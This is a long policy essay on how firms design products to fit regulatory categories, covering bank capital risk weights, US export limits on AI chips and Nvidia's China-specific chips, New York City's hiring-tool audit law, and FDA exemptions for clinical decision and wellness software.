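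Suppose that, after expected losses and funding costs, $100 in a government bond earns $0.20 a year, $100 lent to a solid company earns $1, and $100 lent to a shaky one earns $2. Under a flat 8% capital requirement, each requires $8 of capital, so the returns on that capital are 2.5%, 12.5% and 25%. This gives the bank a strong incentive to drop the bond. One reason the Basel Committee gave for using risk weights was that they do not deter banks from holding liquid, low-risk assets.

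Even with risk weights, banks are still tempted to choose the riskier assets within each class, because every asset in a class has the same capital requirement. Basel I required $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company, whether the company was solid or shaky. A flat ratio is in effect a weighting scheme with one class. Adding classes reduces the temptation within each one but creates more boundaries for banks to exploit.

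### The repairs and where they stand in 2026

Since the financial crisis, regulators have kept the risk weights but added cruder limits. The first is the leverage ratio in Basel III, the post-crisis standard, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, whatever the weights. If we ignore small differences in what counts as capital, a bank must meet the higher of the two requirements. A bank with $900 of government bonds and $100 of corporate loans needs the $30 of capital required by the leverage ratio, rather than the $8 required under the weights.

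The backstop brings back some of the distortion that Koehn and Santomero described. The same bank could take on more risk by swapping $275 of its bonds for corporate loans, and it would need no more capital because its weighted requirement would only just reach $30. The leverage ratio works best as a limit that few banks reach.

A leverage test also depends on what counts as exposure. American banks already had one before 2007, but assets held in conduits escaped it. New accounting rules would have put those assets on the banks' balance sheets unless an outsider took on most of the *expected* loss. That loss was tiny for debt with almost no history of default. Banks transferred it to investors by selling them small notes, worth about 0.1% of the conduit's assets by one industry estimate, and kept the risk of large, unlikely losses. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way, and less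 than $1 billion of its roughly $93 billion in conduit assets stayed on its balance sheet. The Basel III leverage ratio is harder to escape because it counts many off-balance-sheet commitments directly.

The second repair is the output floor. Since the 2004 Basel II standard, large banks have been able to calculate many of their risk weights with their own models, which gives them a reason to prefer models that produce low risk estimates. The floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. If that total is $100 and the bank's models produce $50, the bank must use $72.50, and its capital requirement rises from $4 to $5.80.

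These reforms are incomplete. EU banks have had to meet the leverage ratio since June 2021. US regulators loosened the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks, effective April 2026, after concluding that it discouraged banks from dealing in Treasury bonds. The EU is phasing in the output floor, which stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain planned to start in 2027. US regulators proposed their version of the wider Basel package in 2023 and began rewriting it after strong opposition from banks.

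None of this would have addressed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, whose leverage ratio was about 8%. The floor doesn't raise capital requirements for government bonds either, because 72.5% of a zero risk weight is still zero. The Basel Committee reviewed the zero weight after the euro crisis, but reported in 2017 that its members could not agree on a change. Supervisors can still act without a rule change. When European authorities tested banks against losses on government debt in autumn 2011 and demanded more capital, euro-area banks outside the five troubled countries cut their holdings of Italian government debt from €73 billion to €44 billion in three months, though market panic was also pushing them to sell.

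### Where the comparison with AI stops

Losses on mortgages, guarantees and Greek bonds can all be measured in money, so a supervisor can add them up, and a researcher can compare the capital that a rule required with the losses that followed. AI risk has no agreed unit. There is no accepted way to add the risk of a hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants to the risk of a model that helps someone design a weapon, so a regulator cannot say that one legal category carries a fifth of the risk of another. A risk weight is an estimate of loss, even when it is wrong, whereas a threshold of 10^25 FLOP measures the computation used to train a model.

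Bank losses also come to light. Losses in the conduits took years to appear, but then the price of the paper moved in a single day and every sponsor had to pay. If an exempt AI system treats people unfairly, the harm falls on people outside the company, who may never learn of it. According to INSEAD Knowledge, financial firms and regulators can also build models from extensive data on past crises, while AI has no comparable record. A legislature could leave a dangerous class of AI systems exempt for years without any figure showing the mistake.

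The backstops are hard to copy for the same reason. A leverage ratio works because every bank already reports its total assets. The nearest equivalents for an AI developer are its computing power and its spending, and lawmakers already use both to draw the category boundaries.

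## Export limits on AI chips and the chips designed to pass them

AI chips are easier to classify than AI risk, because their makers publish how fast they calculate and exchange data. Since October 2022, the United States has used these figures to decide which chips companies may send to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, sets the limits. For most of this period, it has presumed that it would refuse a license for any chip above the limits. A chip below them needs no license, which puts it in a safe category. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has built at least three data-center chips to fit this category.

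### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) aimed to keep advanced computing away from China's military, weapons laboratories and surveillance agencies. A chip needed a license if it met two conditions together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and it had to reach a processing score of 4,800:

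processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 GB/s. Interconnect speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results.

The license requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by cutting either figure. For the A800, it kept the processing speed and slowed the interconnect to 400 GB/s. Reuters reported on the chip in early November 2022, a month after the rule. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter, before the rule came out. The government had warned the company by letter in August. In spring 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the interconnect cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The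 H800's processing score was 15,832, more than three times the limit.

The rule covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted speed, so a chipmaker could not have complied by slowing a chip with a software setting that customers could undo. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

### How DeepSeek worked around the slower interconnect

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 consists largely of specialized subnetworks called experts. In most layers, the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to 8 of 256 experts, which sit on different chips. DeepSeek found that moving this data between chips took about as long as the calculations, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one and then the other.

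DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that let chips calculate on one batch of data while exchanging another. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, describes the cut in bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s as a design constraint. The company therefore avoided splitting single calculations across chips during training, and it gave each server eight fast network cards to compensate.

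The 20 reserved units are about 15% of the chip, a rough measure of the computing capacity lost to communication. The export rule accounts for only part of that loss. Traffic between servers ran over a separate network at about 50 GB/s per chip, which the rule had not slowed, and a company with unrestricted H100s would also have wanted to use that network sparingly. DeepSeek's account is good evidence that skilled engineers could train a leading model on the permitted chip, but it doesn't show how much cheaper the same work would have been on the H100.

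### The 2023 limits and the H20

American officials had reached a similar view of the H800 before V3 existed. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the agency believed chips like Nvidia's could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. It kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure of how advanced a chip is:

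performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic circuits in mm²

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says the density threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds". A data-center chip now needed a license if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. CSET suggests officials worried about Chinese companies using larger numbers of weaker chips to train large models. A TPP limit of 1,600 with no density threshold would also have covered discontinued products and gaming chips, which the government did not want to control.

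Chips just below these levels fell into a middle band. Their exporters had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. Export Compliance Daily reported the bounds of this band. It also reported that the agency expanded the controls because it considered chips below the 2022 limits still useful for training AI with military applications.

The A800 and H800 both exceeded the new limits. On 9 November 2023, 23 days after the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the specifications of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. The H20 figures in the table come from that report. The other chips' figures come from Nvidia's data sheets and chip documentation, except for the H800's interconnect speed, which comes from DeepSeek.

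| Chip or limit | TPP | Interconnect, GB/s | Density, TPP per mm² | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Nvidia |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Nvidia |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Nvidia |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | DeepSeek; Nvidia's H100 figures for the rest |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | SemiAnalysis |
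| License needed, 2022 | 4,800 or more | and 600 or more | not counted | not counted | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| License needed, 2023 | 4,800 or more | not counted | any | not counted | CSET |
| | or 1,600 or more | not counted | and 5.92 or more | not counted | CSET |
| Notification needed, 2023 | 2,400 to 4,800 | not counted | 1.6 to 5.92 | not counted | CSET |
| | or 1,600 or more | not counted | 3.2 to 5.92 | not counted | CSET |

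A graduated rule had replaced the single trigger, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the lowest tier. The chip's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold and its density is about 9% below the 3.2 threshold, so it avoided even the notification requirement. Nvidia also restored the interconnect to 900 GB/s, since the new rule no longer used interconnect speed as a criterion.

Chipmakers could also lower a chip's density by leaving circuits idle, because, as CSET notes, the measure counts the entire area of the logic. The H20 appears to use the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its computing capacity disabled. A chip half the size with the same performance would have had a density of about 5.8 and required notification.

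Nvidia did something similar with a gaming chip. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,285, above the 4,800 threshold at which gaming chips needed notification. In December 2023 the company introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,707.

### Why the H20's memory matters

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits counted how fast a chip reads its own memory. The 2022 text explicitly excluded memory from its definition of transfer rate. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does.

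This matters most when someone runs a finished model. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter used to compute it. Suppose a model uses 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 GB. The H20 can read them about 57 times a second (4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB) and the H100 about 48 times, which limits each chip to that many tokens per second for one user. Memory speed sets this limit, because at roughly two operations per parameter the H20 could do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 tokens a second.

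When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, so calculation speed matters more. In this example, the H20 reaches its processing limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. These figures leave out the extra memory each conversation needs, which favors the H20. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models.

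Training is different because the chip processes many tokens in parallel and can use all its calculating power. It would take nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But the distinction between training and running models has since become less clear. Reasoning models such as o1 generate a lot of text for each answer, and developers train them partly on large numbers of trial answers that the models generate themselves. Both uses benefit from fast memory, and both became much more important after officials settled the 2023 limits.

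### The H20 license and the 2026 terms

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a license to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months later the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments.

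The next change eased the limits on a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with the same processing power as the H100 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Chips in this group still need a license, whereas the H20 was once exempt.

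Several conditions make it hard to design a chip just to pass the new limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any change in its specifications since launch. Total exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would fail the requirement of prior American sales, and its export allowance would be zero. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

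Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government also simultaneously raised semiconductor tariffs, using the same performance thresholds. The 25% tariff applies to H200s because they enter the United States from Taiwan before going on to China.

Few chips arrived at first. In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had been exported. By then, China's limits were tighter than those of the US. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August under its own import licenses, but that most of the chips the US had allowed each company to buy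 had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to ship more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

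### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent time on one abroad. CSET pointed this out in 2023, when new rules stopped Chinese firms from buying restricted chips for their foreign subsidiaries but let them keep using foreign cloud providers. The gap stayed open for three years. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the export limits through data centers in third countries.

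The new rule has its own threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP in total, the capacity of about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a site on paper. The law firm is already advising operators to consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to know how operators will respond.

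### How much the rules explain

The evidence that these limits shaped Nvidia's products is very strong. Within weeks of each new rule, a new Nvidia chip for China became public, and Nvidia had reduced only specifications that the rule counted. Outside the restricted countries, a buyer had no technical reason to prefer an H800 to an H100. Nvidia's rival AMD also sold a reduced chip for China, the MI308.

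There are too few products for a statistical test of bunching, and a chip can be close to a limit without having been designed to pass it. The 2026 limit of 21,000 is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example of a qualifying chip. AMD had launched the MI325X more than a year earlier, so the regulators fitted the limit to the chip. They probably did the same with the A100 in 2022. The H20, by contrast, appeared after the limits it narrowly passes.

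Nvidia also had an ordinary commercial motive. It told investors in November 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had recently supplied 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. It could have obeyed the rules by leaving that market, but it made the chips because of Chinese demand and gave them odd specifications to stay within the limits.

Whether this was regulatory arbitrage depends on the chip and its use. The H800 comes close, because it kept nearly all the training ability that the rule was meant to restrict. The H20 lost most of that ability, as the government wanted, but was still excellent at running models.

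The chip case is much weaker evidence of hidden risk, because the Bureau of Industry and Security never declared the permitted chips harmless. Its 2022 rule kept many of them on a list of "lower-level" items that needed a license for countries such as Iran and North Korea. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency said its technical limits might need re-evaluation over time. It kept watching the permitted chips and revised the limits after a year, whereas bank supervisors left the zero risk weight on Greek bonds in place through a debt crisis.

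### Was a weaker chip good enough?

Officials have disagreed about how much of a success a redesigned chip is. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the chip still enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day". Later that month she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except the most powerful ones, which could train frontier models. By that standard the H20 was a partial success. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, somewhat supported this view in 2024 when he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been his company's problem, and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

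The Trump administration also made a commercial argument. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the 2026 terms, Kessler said H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

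Critics reply that the government was measuring the wrong thing. A group of former officials and security specialists, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 that the H20 was powerful for running models, and that much of the recent progress in AI came from running models. The government had partly accepted the technical point in April, when it made memory bandwidth a reason to require a license. The 2026 terms also limit memory bandwidth, but the limit is more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth.

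Other critics oppose any such limits. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports fit that prediction, since AsiaOne attributes them to a desire to rely less on American technology. But China was subsidizing its own chip industry long before 2022, so the export limits may have sped up that policy without causing it.

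## Exempting software that only advises a human: hiring tools and medical software

Some American rules for AI depend on what a person does with a program's output. If a recruiter or doctor makes the final decision, the software may be exempt. The EU AI Act has a related exemption for systems that only prepare a human decision. Lawmakers assume that the person will catch the software's mistakes. But adding a human sign-off is usually much cheaper than changing the software, so the exemption also gives companies an easy way to avoid regulation.

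### What New York City's hiring law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

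An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat anything lower as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. The city law sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), published by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, explains that the law does not require an employer with a poor result to take any specific action, although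 other discrimination laws still apply.

The agency also decided what "substantially assist or replace" means. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

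The agency revised its definition after employers, software companies and advocacy groups commented on a first draft. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition. Software companies have continued to seek narrow definitions. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would cover a tool only if it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision.

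Two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, because the test depends on how each one weighs the output. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 30% and the scores of two interviewers 35% each, so the tool does not have the largest weight. Interviewers often give most people similar marks. If each interviewer's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the tool's scores have one of 20, and the three are unrelated, the tool accounts for about 90% of the variation in the final scores and largely decides the ranking. The rule does not specify whether weight means the percentage in the formula or the effect on the final scores, and an investigator would need the employer's formula and scores to see that the two differ.

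### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues tested how the law worked by having 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched 391 employers' websites and profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had chosen the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates. They then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

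| | Employers | Published audits | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. If researchers found no audit for an employer, it may not use such a tool, or may use one and have decided that the law does not cover it. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have done an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where nobody could find them. Researchers cannot tell from outside which of these employers are breaking the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

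The replies to the researchers' emails suggest how employers used this freedom. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. On its website, one employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That is not enough to exempt them, since the law can also cover a tool because of how much weight the employer gives it.

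This is good evidence that the law produced little information, but much weaker evidence that it changed behavior. The researchers did not see how employers made hiring decisions before or after the law took effect, so they could not tell whether anyone had given a tool less weight to avoid an audit. The only employer that described a clear response withdrew its tools from New York rather than relabelling them. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants.

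Employers have a strong reason to decide that they are exempt. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit that suggests discrimination could expose the employer to much more expensive federal action or private lawsuits. The published audits were mostly favorable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, but employers with bad results also had more reason not to publish.

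Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although not all of it scores people. Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants. Tools that appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often have violated it, depending on the missing data.

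### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

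The agency also depended on complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the agency. Even a working hotline would have helped little, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. These steps could begin to solve the problem of null compliance, because an investigator who watches a recruiter use a tool can see how much the recruiter relies on it. Checking websites more carefully would only find mistakes by employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them.

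Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibit employers from using AI in discriminatory ways and require them to give notice when they use it in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The amendments do not repeat New York City's test of whether a tool substantially assists a decision, so an employer has less to gain by describing its software as a minor input.

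### Medical software that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software through the 21st Century Cures Act, including certain programs that advise doctors and other health care professionals. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, set out the four conditions such a program must meet:

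1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

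A program that meets all four is legally not a device. Its developer can sell it without FDA review.

In September 2022 the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. It classified a program as a device if the program gave one specific answer rather than a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. The agency reasoned that such outputs direct a doctor's judgment instead of supporting it.

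Many developers apparently responded by designing their software to show several options even when only one made medical sense, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*. Critics made the same complaint, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). If this happened often, it is a clear case of a safe category making products worse, because a doctor gains nothing from seeing an unsuitable treatment listed beside the right one. But both accounts come from law firms that advise companies on such rules, and neither includes a count of the affected products, which would be hard to make because developers do not have to register exempt software.

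The FDA relaxed its policy on 6 January 2026. It still considers a program a device if it gives a single answer, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this approach lets the agency start enforcing the rules later. They also note that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for a revision of this size.

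Faruq and Deoras give pairs of examples that show how small a difference can move a program across the boundary.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyzes the image itself |
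| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose infections |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

The differences have a medical purpose. A doctor who has to act within minutes has little time to check a recommendation, and no doctor can easily check how software interpreted an image. But while the FDA treats a 90-day prediction more leniently than a 24-hour one, Gonzalez and Newberger write that the agency has not made clear how it treats predictions over periods in between. A developer with a model that predicts heart attacks within a week could retrain it to predict them within three months. The software would then flag many of the same patients, and doctors might respond just as urgently.

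### One diagnostic tool, before and after

A hypothetical program suggests a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, laboratory values and blood pressure at recent visits, and displays only the name of a disease. It meets the first condition because it uses separate readings rather than a continuous signal, and the second because doctors understand how each reading relates to the patient's care. It fails the third because it gives a single diagnosis, but the FDA would overlook this if other diagnoses were highly improbable.

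The program fails the fourth condition because it gives only the name of a medical condition, so a doctor can't check its reasoning. The developer therefore adds a screen that lists the data the program used, explains in plain language how the developer built and tested the model, and warns about missing information. If the medical condition doesn't require urgent action, the FDA would no longer regulate the program.

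The model makes as many mistakes as before, so the developer has made a safer product, as Congress intended, only if doctors read the new screen and reject bad suggestions. If they click past it, the change is close to regulatory arbitrage, because only the presentation is different.

The 2026 guidance makes the screen easier to write. Gonzalez and Newberger found that the FDA now seems to expect less detail, such as a summary of the general approach, and wants developers to avoid overloading doctors with information. A short explanation may be more useful than a long one that doctors don't read, but the FDA has also relaxed its limits on software that gives a single answer. Doctors may therefore see fewer alternatives and have less information with which to question the answer.

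### Wellness products, which have no reviewer

The Cures Act also excludes software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) extends similar treatment to other low-risk products, including some that mention a disease. The agency does not intend to check whether these products are devices or, if they are, to enforce the usual requirements, such as reporting injuries and malfunctions. The FDA points out that the exemption does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

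People use these products without a professional involved, so the exemption depends mainly on what the developer claims. A company can claim that a product helps users manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It can also claim that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle.

The distinction between wellness and medical treatment is difficult to apply to a chatbot. Suppose a company sells one as a treatment for anxiety, then changes its advertising to offer help with stress. People with anxiety disorders may keep using it in the same way. Changing the advertising isn't always enough to make the chatbot a wellness product, because the FDA's conditions also cover a product's interface and functions, and treatment guidance would disqualify it. But a chatbot can produce such guidance in one conversation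 and not in the next. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the FDA's new guidance does not specifically address AI products. An FDA advisory committee on AI for mental health had raised questions about where wellness ends and medical treatment begins.

The FDA has moved the boundary of its wellness category to include some products that measure blood pressure. It had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes wearable fitness trackers, arguing that a blood pressure reading was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. But in January 2026 it listed a wrist-worn blood pressure monitor as an example of a wellness product, provided that the manufacturer had validated the readings and made no medical claims.

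The earlier rule had been applied unevenly. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, small, cautious companies asked the FDA about features that large technology companies already sold, and learned that their own products would count as medical devices. This left them worse off than companies that went ahead without asking.

Under the new rule, a wellness product may tell a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not describe the user's reading as abnormal or name a disease. To stay in the safe category, a developer has to leave out the reason for the advice, which a worried user most needs to know.

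### How well people check AI advice

Yew and colleagues doubt that adding a human "veneer" to escape regulation makes a system safer, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. The FDA calls this tendency automation bias. A person may follow a bad suggestion or miss a problem because the software did not point it out. The agency considers this more likely when a decision is urgent, so it regulates software for emergencies more strictly.

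Experiments support the concern about over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

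These figures give a rough idea of how much protection a reviewer provides. If a tool is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases and experienced reviewers get 46% of those cases right, about 2.7 errors remain. With the least experienced reviewers, about 4 remain. The reduction in risk therefore depends on the reviewer, but neither the Cures Act nor New York City's law requires anyone to measure it.

The Cures Act relies on explanations to make review effective. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations do this by having 457 clinicians diagnose patients described in written cases (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

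| Advice from the AI model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Normal model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Deliberately biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

Explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians from bad advice, since the difference between the two biased versions was not statistically significant. By these figures, a tool without explanations would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of its advice were as bad as the biased model's. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third, though that improvement is uncertain.

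Both experiments used medical images, which disqualify software from the exemption, and the explanations in the second were only highlighted areas on X-rays. Written advice can mislead doctors too, though a written account of the reasoning might help more than highlighting. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, received written advice from a chatbot. Doctors whose advice included some deliberate errors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none.

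Hiring decisions also seem vulnerable. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too in up to 90% of cases. Under New York City's rules, a tool with this much influence could still be exempt if the employer listed it as one criterion among several.

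The participants in these studies faced no real consequences, and the researchers planted more errors than a good product would make. People may be more careful with real patients and applicants, but they may also be busier.

### The case for exempting advice

A doctor may consult a textbook or a colleague without the FDA reviewing the advice first. Software that summarizes a treatment guideline does much the same job, and a long approval process would delay it and raise its price. Small clinics might lose the most because they have fewer specialists to ask. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it held back useful new tools. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary AI advice made clinicians slightly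 more accurate, which partly supports the critics.

Even when the software is exempt, a doctor who follows a bad recommendation can still face a malpractice claim, and an employer that uses a biased tool can still face a discrimination claim, so both have a reason to check the software.

Liability works less well for errors that are spread across many users. Suppose a program misses a disease in 1 of every 50 patients who have it. A doctor who sees ten such patients a year has about an 82% chance of seeing no missed cases, and so has little reason to distrust the program. Across 10,000 such patients, the program would miss about 200. The developer is in the best position to notice the pattern, but a developer of exempt software has no duty to look for it or report it to the FDA.

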